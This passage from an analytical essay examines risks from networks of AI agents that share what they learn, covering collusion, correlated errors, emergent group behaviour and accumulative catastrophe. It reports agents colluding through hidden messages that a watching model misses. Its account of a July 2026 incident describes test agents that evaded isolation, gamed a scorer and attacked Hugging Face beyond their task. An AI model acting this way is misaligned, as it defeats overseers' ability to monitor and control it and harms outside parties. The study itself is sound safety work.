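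A network also needs much more testing. All copies of a frozen model can share one set of tests, but a million agents that have each learned different things might need a million sets. Tests of single agents can also miss how they behave together. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents passed standard safety tests alone but adopted misaligned positions when enough other agents held them.

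### Correcting values after release

Continual learning could also make it easier to correct an agent's values. If a frozen model behaves badly in some situation, its developer can change its instructions or wait for the next version. A developer could retrain a continual learner on that situation within days. The 2026 post suggests that a developer could also give each agent a little safety training every day before it returns to work. That would restore some of the last-mover advantage, since safety training would again be the agent's most recent training until it resumed work.

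A method that teaches skills well won't necessarily teach values well, and the extra safety training that Shao and colleagues tried recovered little of the safety that had been lost. But GPT-5.1's results suggest that some models can keep to a goal under pressures that make other models drift from it, and developers may learn to make more models do this.

Good norms can spread by the same routes as bad ones, as the repair did in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. A habit of checking a refund against the shop's rules would also reach half the network in 142 rounds if agents copied it 5% more readily. The conformity study measured how large a stubborn minority has to be to tip a group, and found that groups could tip in either direction, but at different thresholds. A group that had become misaligned stayed that way after the manipulation stopped, so something had to push it back.

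Changes in an agent's values can also be improvements. The values an agent starts with are its developer's best attempt, and some survey respondents hoped that agents would come to understand human values better over time. It is difficult to tell improvement from drift, but it is easier when the agent keeps its lessons as text that people can read and when there is a limit to how far the agent can change.

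According to the post, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents to the public that can change without limit and in ways nobody can read, but others will probably release open versions once the technology is widespread. Anyone could run an open version, and no developer could ensure that it got its daily safety training.

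## Could the network do things that no single agent would do?

A group of agents can do harm even if every agent works properly and has good values. Hammond and colleagues divide these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

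### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

To test for miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. When both copies had to respond to the same street scene, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

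Both trained copies had learned their local rule correctly. Agents in one shared-learning network could avoid the problem by agreeing on a rule, but two separate networks might settle on different rules. Their agents would then clash more reliably the more thoroughly each network had learned its own rule.

Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 test, as an example of conflict. In it, agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Related work suggests this is because when one agent takes too much, others often take more too. Newer models may do better, but shared learning could make such failures harder to notice.

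Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season doubles, up to that limit. Together, the agents can take 50 tonnes a season forever. One agent discovers that taking 10% more each season raises its score, and the others copy it. They take 55 tonnes, which leaves 45 to grow to 90. Next season they take 60.5, leaving 29.5 to grow to 59. In the third season they try to take 66.55 tonnes, so they take all 59 and the lake is empty. For all three seasons, every agent's score is higher than under the sustainable rule, so a network that shares whatever scores well would spread the practice.

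The main example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. The software raised stations' margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude.

Programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns €1,500 that day, but its rival matches the cut the next day, and from then on both earn €600. The first station gains €500 once and loses €400 every day afterwards, so by the third day it is worse off than if it had kept its price high. A program can learn this from experience on its own, and if its rival learns it too, prices stay high.

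A shared-learning network would spread that discovery from one town to the next. Hammond and colleagues list few remedies, but they include work from 2023 in which researchers reduced collusion by making the pricing programs learn separately. A network that shares what its agents learn would remove that protection unless it kept competitors' agents apart.

Agents can also collude through messages that look innocent. In a study by Motwani and others, one language model hid a message in ordinary text for another to decode while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The models succeeded considerably more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Agents that had spent months learning from one another would share a lot of this knowledge, which would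 put an outside overseer at a disadvantage.

### What shared learning adds

Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The table shows how shared learning would probably affect each one, judging by the way the sharing works.

| Risk factor | How it leads to failure | Probable effect of shared learning |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Weaker inside the network, stronger between the network and outsiders |
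| Network effects | A small change to one agent or link changes the whole group | Stronger, because every link can carry lasting lessons |
| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour bad behaviour | Stronger, because agents copy whatever scores well |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in feedback loops | Stronger, because the agents never stop adapting |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | Mixed, because agents may know each other better but can change after promising |
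| Emergent agency | The group gains goals or abilities that its members lack | Stronger, because agents can combine their skills |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction gives attackers new openings | Stronger, because one false lesson can reach many agents |

Some of the resulting harm could be gradual. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden disasters, such as a blackout in an electricity grid run by AI, from slow erosion, such as the political polarisation that social media can produce. Slow erosion can be harder to notice than a blackout, because each agent may pass its tests every month while the group's combined effect gets steadily worse.

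### Patterns, abilities and goals

Emergent agency is goal-directed behaviour that a group shows but none of its members shows alone. Termites are the standard example. A single termite can't build a mound and doesn't seem to be trying to, but the easiest way to predict the colony's behaviour is to assume it is building one.

People often run together three claims about such groups, and each needs different evidence.

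The weakest claim is that the group shows a pattern nobody planned. To support it, researchers need to show that the pattern appears in the group but not in the members' instructions or in their behaviour when alone. Even very simple programs can produce such a pattern. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a biology textbook was listed for about $24 million. Nobody had wanted that price, and it would be a mistake to say that the pair had a goal.

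A stronger claim is that the group has an ability its members lack. Supporting it requires comparing the group with a single agent that has the same tools and as much total computing time. If a thousand agents finish in a day what one agent could finish in a thousand days, the group is faster but not otherwise more able. That speed can still be dangerous because it gives people less time to react.

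The strongest claim is that a group of agents can itself pursue a goal. Hammond and colleagues accept this description whenever it helps predict what the group will do. They imagine moderation programs on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, although each program only filters posts or tries to keep users engaged. Researchers could test whether the shift was a goal by changing which posts kept users engaged. A group goal would be a useful explanation if the programs went on pushing opinion in the same direction by other means, but if the push stopped, the shift was a side effect.

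At the start of 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, but they did know of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without a central coordinator.

### Conventions that nobody chose

The clearest laboratory evidence for unplanned patterns among language models comes from a naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents could see only their own last five games. Their instructions did not mention a group or offer any reward for agreement across it.

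With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed. So local rewards were enough to produce a rule that the whole group followed.

The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. When Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, agents with no history showed no significant preference for either. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched their partner's and nearly always switched after a mismatch. But by the third game, a bias had appeared. In one test, agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents therefore matched on M more often, which made them still more likely to choose it.

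Like the misalignment in the conformity study described earlier, this bias would not have shown up in tests of single agents. A preference between two letters is harmless, but the same process could bias a group of agents about which loan applicants to trust.

A group kept its convention until the researchers added enough agents that always used the other letter, and then everyone switched. A smaller number of these committed agents remained a minority with their own letter. The number needed was larger when the group already used the letter it tended to favour, and how much larger varied widely from model to model. The necessary share was 10–40% of a group in earlier theory and about 25% in experiments with people, which would be six agents out of 24.

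A 25% threshold may not protect even a large network, because agents are easy to copy. An attacker would need to add about 333,000 agents to make up a quarter of a network that already had a million. That would take money and computers, rather than the political movement needed to persuade as many people. Checking who owns each agent before counting its influence could limit this.

Only the five games in their context held these agents to a convention. A convention trained into the weights would probably be harder to replace.

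### Intelligence in pieces

If groups of agents can form conventions that no member chose, they might also develop intelligence that no single member has. Tomašev and others argued in December 2025 that general intelligence could first appear as a network of narrower agents. If they are right, a developer who watches only for one extremely capable model could miss it.

In an example from Hammond and colleagues, one AI system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third works out how to make them. If connected, they could repeatedly design, test and improve a compound until they arrived at a dangerous chemical that none of them could have designed alone. A machine learning method called actor-critic is a small, well-understood version of this. One component chooses the next action, and another only estimates how well things are likely to turn out. Neither can plan,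 but when trained together they can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

Shared learning would make this easier, since the network could record which combinations had worked. It would also make the danger harder to test for. A safety test checks whether a single model can do something dangerous, and every model in the network might accurately score low even if the network as a whole could do it.

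One objection is that connecting narrow skills doesn't produce general intelligence. Something has to decide which skill a new problem needs and notice when the answer makes no sense, and that is much of what people mean by general intelligence. Another is that work goes wrong when one agent hands it to another. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, a job with ten handovers succeeds only about 60% of the time. A single capable model avoids most of these failures. The models behind today's agents are also fairly general already, so a future network might well consist mostly of copies of one broad model. These objections make it less likely that general intelligence will arrive first through a network of specialists, but they are much weaker evidence that a group can't be more capable than its members.

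The philosopher Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, also includes people in the network. She argues that very capable AI systems will spread across the internet and combine with leading apps and search engines. She expects people to exchange information with these systems constantly, through phones, wearable computers or eventually brain implants, and so become working parts of a "global brain". She thinks this is already true or likely to be within five to ten years.

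From this she derives the AI megasystem control problem, which is that services owned by different companies may organise themselves into larger systems that nobody can see into and that ordinary alignment methods can't control. For example, one company's shopping assistant might send customers to another company's pricing agent, whose sales then teach a third company's advertising agent what to promote. Each company could test its own product, but none could test the combination without access to the others. Ferrarotti and colleagues call groups like this "black boxes within black boxes", because both the agents and their interactions are hard to interpret.

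Parts of Schneider's argument are weak. She counts today's chatbots as "hyperintelligent" because they outperform people at some things, despite serious faults at others. That definition makes her first premise easy to accept, but much less remarkable than it sounds. She concedes that it is hard to tell whether a global brain exists because it could have hidden capacities, which makes her claim hard to refute. The world economy also connects billions of people and processes information that nobody fully understands, yet few people would call it a brain. Rival companies also have reasons to keep their systems separate.

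The control problem can arise without a global brain. Three companies' agents could mislead millions of customers through interactions nobody had tested, even if the combined system had no mind or goal.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed independent account of how a large group of advanced agents organised itself.

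OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer-security skills, many with tasks that were impossible as set. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

The agents were trying to get a passing score on the impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out the answers that the automated scorer would accept, but they assumed that it would also check how they had found them. As METR understands it, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Working together did not correct the mistake, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about it.

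The group developed a division of labour. One agent became a coordinator after taking over the notes of another agent that had the same task but less computing budget left. While the coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.

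The agents also invented rules for working together, including words for claiming a job, pausing it or objecting to it. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. When the missing agent came back, it thanked its replacement. The rules didn't always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead.

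Useful conventions spread by copying. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and other agents copied it. After a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures. These conventions were far more elaborate than a shared letter, and nobody had designed the test to produce them.

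Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. But the agent that proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

### What kind of group was it?

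The incident clearly showed patterns that nobody had planned. There is also fairly good evidence that the group had abilities its members lacked. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A lone agent could not have done some of the experiments because the results arrived only after it had stopped running. But the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination was helpful and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the group still had no general way to fool the scorer.

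It is much less clear whether the group had a goal of its own. As agents came and went, it kept pursuing the same aim, and it tried new routes when old ones failed. However, the agents had started with much the same aim, so the group's goal was largely theirs. Darius and colleagues had written in December 2025 that no software agents set their own goals without an overall goal from their developers. The incident is compatible with that, since OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing the test, although attacking another company was their own addition.

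Being in the group seems to have affected what agents were willing to do. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. However, the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. To measure the group's influence, researchers would have to run the same agents alone and count how many still attacked. Training may also explain some of the agents' willingness to join, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

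The incident only partly supports the idea of intelligence in pieces. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The group benefited from numbers, shared notes and specialised roles, but it was not a collection of narrow systems with complementary skills.

The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. METR warns that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, terms that one LessWrong commenter called extremely restrictive. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained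 undisclosed. Writing in a personal capacity, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

This incident was not an example of the network that Soltoggio and colleagues described, because the agents shared messages and files for a few days within one company's test and did not form a lasting network that learned. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when the main coordinators of the attack stopped running, apparently because something outside the group ended their runs. But their messages remained on the board. A later set of agents found the board and also began signing messages, so it had become a memory bank that nobody intended to create.

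OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If cooperating there earned them better scores, training could have strengthened the habit in the model's weights, and so in every later copy, including copies that had never seen a board. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this is a guess, but OpenAI could check it by comparing versions of the model saved before and after May.

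## Are many independent agents safer than a few large models?

The agents in the July 2026 incident were nearly all copies of one model, whereas Soltoggio and colleagues describe agents with their own goals and independence. They argue that such agents could form an "efficient, diverse and resilient democracy of AI", which would counter the rise of a few large, centralised models. In the Loughborough University press release, Soltoggio said this would significantly reduce the risk of domination by a few large systems.

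Using many independent agents has several safety advantages. If one model ran every power station in a country, a fault in it could black out every city at once, and anyone who gained control of it would control all the stations. If a thousand separately trained agents ran the stations, a fault in one would black out one district, and engineers could compare the faulty agent with the 999 still working to find out what had gone wrong. Anyone who wanted to misuse the agents would have to persuade many owners. The agents would also have tried many ways of doing the job, so there would probably be an alternative when the usual method failed.

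All these benefits require the agents to fail at different times and for different reasons. Sharing what they learn makes the network useful, but it also makes the agents more alike, which weakens this protection.

### A simulated society of agents

*Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024) gives the idea some experimental support. The researchers put ten agents, all running on Claude 2.1, into a simulated cocktail party with no assigned roles or goals. In each of 30 rounds, agents could invite one another to talk, accept or refuse, and leave when they liked. They increasingly talked with the same few partners, and the content of close pairs' conversations moved away from the group's average. Agents that started out identical became somewhat different just by having different conversations.

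The researchers then had pairs of agents play a game. Each player received $100 and put some of it into a shared pot, which grew by 30% and was split equally. A player gets back only 65 cents of each dollar they put in, but if both put in everything, each ends up with $130. Agents that had not been to the party contributed $72.50 on average, compared with $87.80 for pairs that had often talked there and $97 for pairs that had been there but never met.

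The agents from the party also coped better with a selfish partner. After playing against an agent that contributed nothing, agents without a shared history cut their contributions from $72.50 to $34, and their next partners cut theirs from $80 to $27. In two groups from the party, the first agent's contribution fell only from $100 to about $80 in one group and $87 in the other, and the next agent's did not fall.

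This is early evidence from ten copies of one model, although Claude 3 Opus gave consistent results. The selfish agent kept its money but did not try to win others over. The party may also have worked by filling the agents' contexts with friendly talk. One agent explained its contribution by citing its "rich dialogues" with its partner about human dignity. Giving other agents an equally friendly text to read would show whether the socializing itself mattered.

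The results also don't show that differences between agents made the group safer. The agents seem to have cooperated because they picked up the same cooperative habit, and a group could pick up a bad habit in the same way. Lai and colleagues warn that toxic agents could become central, that agents in hub positions could abuse their influence, and that groups could turn into echo chambers.

A separate task tested diversity more directly by asking agents to write sentences containing seven unrelated words. Sentences from pairs that formed on their own varied slightly more than those from a single agent asked repeatedly, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.254). The difference was clear only when the researchers paired agents that were far apart in the network.

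### How many opinions are a thousand agents worth?

Suppose a thousand agents judge whether a program is an attack, and the network uses their average verdict. The reliability of this average depends on the correlation *r* between the agents' errors. If *r* is 0, one agent's mistake tells us nothing about whether another is mistaken too. If *r* is 1, they all make the same mistakes. When each agent's error has variance *v*, a measure of how large errors usually are, the average error of *n* agents has variance

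*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Fully independent agents would have variance *v*/*n*. The number of independent agents that would be as reliable as the real group is therefore

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) credits the reasoning behind this formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With *r* = 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7 independent ones. A thousand agents and a million agents both count as 3.3, because *n*ₑ cannot exceed 1/*r*.

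This number is easy to misread, because a majority vote among the thousand may be much more accurate than a vote among three. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a group in which, with probability *r*, all agents copy one verdict, and otherwise each decides separately. If each agent is right 70% of the time and *r* is 0.3, the majority of a thousand is right about 91% of the time, compared with 78% for three independent agents.

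But in the same example, all thousand agents are wrong together 9% of the time, which would practically never happen if they were independent. This is correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause. For safety, the 9% matters more than the average, because when every agent is wrong, none is left to notice the mistake or take over.

### How alike are today's models?

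*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. It looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

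*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models shared so many errors that they counted as only 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A panel of ten people would count as about 5.8 independent judges on the same task, though this is a rough estimate that treats people as interchangeable. The comparison suggests that tempting wrong answers, which people also fall for, explain only part of the models' shared errors.

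*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. The table shows its results beside Kohli's.

| Judges | Source | Average error correlation | Independent judges they count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, built from five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
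| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Adding the small models doubled the number of independent judges because they made different mistakes, but they also made more mistakes. The mixed group was the most independent but not the most accurate. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok.

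The correlation also depends on the task and the model version. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini were almost uncorrelated (0.12) across 62 tasks. In Kohli's test, a Claude and a Gemini model had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlations between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Counting companies is therefore a poor way to measure diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues. A designer has to measure how the models behave on the task in question.

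Models that make similar mistakes can also outvote those with the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The evidence is more disputed for open-ended questions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models' answers to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of answers with clearly different ideas also passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The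 original answers passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study compared the models with people. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. They also found that changing the prompt made answers more varied, which suggests that some of the similarity is easy to reduce.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how similar models could affect job applicants. Twenty firms with the same kind of vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview anywhere, and if they all used the same language model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of this is reasonable, since firms should agree about applicants who can't do the job. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument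 that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more choice and firms still hire about as many people.

The models in all these tests had not learned from one another while in use. Agents in a shared-learning network built on such models would start out this similar and probably become more so. In Ge and colleagues' system, all agents end up identical, so any number of them would count as only one independent agent.

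### Copies share one outcome

Similarity between agents matters most when it extends to their values. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that advanced AI systems would probably all be aligned, meaning they try to do what people want, or all be misaligned to about the same degree. Training a model costs far more than copying it, so companies will run many copies, and their competitors will probably use similar methods. The values of the first advanced system would then largely determine those of later systems.

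Training many agents independently could be safer or more dangerous than copying one model. Suppose training has a 10% chance of giving a model dangerous values. If a thousand agents are copies of one model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are dangerous and a 90% chance that none are. If each is trained independently, about a hundred will be dangerous on average. Some almost certainly will be, but there is practically no chance that all will be.

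Which group is safer depends on how many dangerous agents it takes to cause a disaster. If it takes a majority, for instance to seize a power grid that the other agents are defending, the independent agents are much safer. But if a single agent could cause the disaster, perhaps by releasing a deadly virus, it would be almost certain with the independent agents, while the identical ones would have a 90% chance of avoiding it. A "democracy of AI" therefore protects well against the first kind of disaster but makes the second kind more likely.

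One objection to Hubinger's argument is that an owner can retrain a well-behaved copy to behave badly, so copies don't necessarily stay alike. Continual learning strengthens this objection, because each agent's values could change as it works, even if nobody intended it. But sharing what they learn makes the agents more alike again, though not necessarily with the values they started with.

### Who would control a network without a centre?

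Learning can be spread across a million agents while a few companies keep control of the network. Soltoggio and colleagues note that few organisations can afford to train the largest models from scratch. If agents can exchange skills only when they run on the same base model, the company that owns that model decides when to change it and who may use it. Any fault in the model is in every agent too.

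Hubs are another source of control. A company that runs the main search service for skills could list its own skills first, delay a competitor's or charge for access. It would decide which lessons agents found, even if it didn't own the agents.

Large networks also tend to attract more members. Suppose one network has ten million security agents, a rival has one million, and a new attack is equally likely to strike any of them first. The first victim has a 91% chance of being in the larger network, whose members would then get the defence first. The owner of a new agent would have good reason to join that network, which would make it larger still. This advantage should be weaker for common problems, which even the smaller network will soon encounter.

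The word "democracy" can also mislead here, because voters get one vote each, while a company can add as many agents as it can pay for.

Open protocols, meaning public rules that let any agent exchange lessons with any other, would make it easier to leave a dominant company. They would help less if everyone still depended on the same hub. Anyone can run an email server, for example, but a few large companies handle much of the world's email.

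Adding rival networks would protect against correlated failure better than adding agents to one network. Suppose there are ten networks, with identical agents inside each and an error correlation of 0.2 between networks. By the formula above, they count as 3.6 independent agents, which is slightly higher than the figure for a thousand agents with a correlation of 0.3. But rivals might also release new skills without enough testing, and if they all bought the same base model, most of the benefit would disappear.

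Using many independent agents also has drawbacks. A central operator can order a recall, but thousands of separate owners may never agree to one. Agents with different goals can also come into conflict, and the more people run their own agents, the more likely it is that one of those people wants to do harm.

In the press release, Soltoggio predicted that large models that neither share nor keep learning would not survive. Two and a half years later, most models in use are still like this, so the choice between a few large models and many independent agents remains largely hypothetical. In practice, systems may well combine the two, with many agents learning on top of a few companies' models.

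### How much can agents share and stay independent?

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a fraction *s* of each agent's judgement comes from lessons that all agents share, and the rest from its own experience. Assume that both sources are equally error-prone and that their errors are unrelated. The correlation between two agents' errors is then

*r* = *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

The table shows what this means for a very large network. Error is the average squared error, as a percentage of the error of an agent that shares nothing.

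| Judgement based on shared lessons | Error of a single agent | Error of the whole group's average | Independent agents the group counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Almost 0% | No limit |
| 10% | 82% | 1% | 82 |
| 25% | 63% | 6% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2 |

Sharing improves each agent but harms the group by making its agents less independent. An owner who cares only about their own agent would choose 50% sharing, which would leave a network of a million agents only as independent as two. Sharing does much less harm at 25%, where each agent still gets three-quarters of the possible improvement and the network is as independent as ten agents. Real networks would be less independent than this because today's models already make similar mistakes before they share anything. But lessons pooled from many agents should be more accurate than one agent's experience, which would make sharing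 more valuable.

Some things are safer to share than others. If agents share a warning that a certain action caused an accident, each can find its own way to avoid another accident. Agents of different designs can draw different conclusions from the same raw data, although they will all miss whatever the data leave out. Sharing a skill as a separate module makes agents alike only on the tasks where they use it. Averaging their weights can make them alike in everything, including the values that determine what they refuse to do.

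Sharing can also reduce exploration. If every agent copies the first defence that works, there may be no agent left looking for a better one. In a network of a thousand agents, 50 could keep working on the problem without borrowing any solutions. If each has a 2% chance per month of finding something better, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed within a month and a 95% chance within three. The other 950 can use the existing defence in the meantime.

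In experiments, Nath and colleagues found that agents learn faster when they share, and that selective sharing works better than sharing everything, so some limits on sharing may not slow learning. Researchers don't yet know how quickly sharing makes agents' mistakes more alike, but they could find out by running the same agents with different amounts of sharing and measuring *r* as the agents learn.

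Until then, it would be sensible to keep the agents that check the network's work outside it, on a different base model and with no access to its shared lessons. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would raise many false alarms and would be more useful for choosing which cases a person should review than for making the final decision.

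## What could these risks add up to over decades?

An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most accounts of how AI might cause one describe a single event, such as an extremely capable system seizing control of the world's computers and factories. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive type. In the accumulative type, many smaller harms weaken society over the years, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

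An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems that each disturb only part of society, such as the job market or the news, and these disturbances make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total. A decisive catastrophe instead starts with one system that can reach almost everything, and each gain in its power makes the next one easier.

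Her main example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break in through household devices, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society still functions, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't restore order because years of disinformation have left too little trust. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

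Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. She also responds to the objection that nobody could track so many small effects by saying that people need better monitoring, but she doesn't say where the critical threshold lies or which signs would show that society was close to it.

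A shared-learning network could cause a sudden catastrophe if a harmful skill reached every agent overnight, or a slow one if a slight change in how agents do their jobs did damage over decades. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that people tend to miss slow harms because there is no dramatic moment to notice, the harm usually has several possible causes, and gradual change is harder to measure than a single dangerous answer. Averages can also mislead. In a study of teenagers that they cite, social media use was associated with feeling better for some, worse for others, and little change for the rest. A network's average safety score could likewise stay level while the agents in one industry became steadily less safe.

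Li and colleagues do not claim that repeated use of AI is harmful. They argue that testing single answers can't settle the question.

### One path, step by step

Suppose a shared-learning network runs the electricity grids of many countries. Each grid has spare generating capacity equal to 20% of peak demand, which costs money and is rarely needed. Every year, the agents find they can manage with less and cut the spare capacity by a twentieth. The first cut is one percentage point and later cuts are smaller, so people reviewing the grids each year see nothing alarming. After 14 years, the spare capacity has fallen below 10%. A heat wave that raises peak demand by 10% now causes blackouts, though it would have caused none at the start.

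The table shows how this could grow into a catastrophe, and what evidence there is for each step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shared-learning agents take over the running of the grids | Conjecture |
| An agent learns a shortcut that scores well but reduces safety | Experiments on single agents, such as the one that learned to grant unreasonable refunds |
| The shortcut spreads through the network | Experiments on agents that exchange text, and on small agents that share useful skills, but none in which a harmful lesson spreads from weights to weights |
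| The agents become so alike that none of them notices the problem | Measurements of shared errors in today's models, but not of how much sharing adds |
| Engineers forget how to run the grids themselves | A theoretical model and some suggestive data, both described below |
| People can't remove the shortcut quickly | Experiments on unlearning in single models |
| A shock causes blackouts in many countries at once | Conjecture |
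| Society never recovers | Conjecture, and the least supported step |

The evidence comes from separate experiments on different systems, and nobody has watched one step lead to the next. Long chains of events are also less likely than they seem. If each of these eight steps had a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have less than a 6% chance of happening. People could break it at several points, for example by passing a law that spare capacity must never fall below 15%. But this is only one path, and a society that depended on such a network would have to avoid all the others as well.

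### Fifty years of small risks

A small risk becomes much larger if people run it every year. Suppose a network has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

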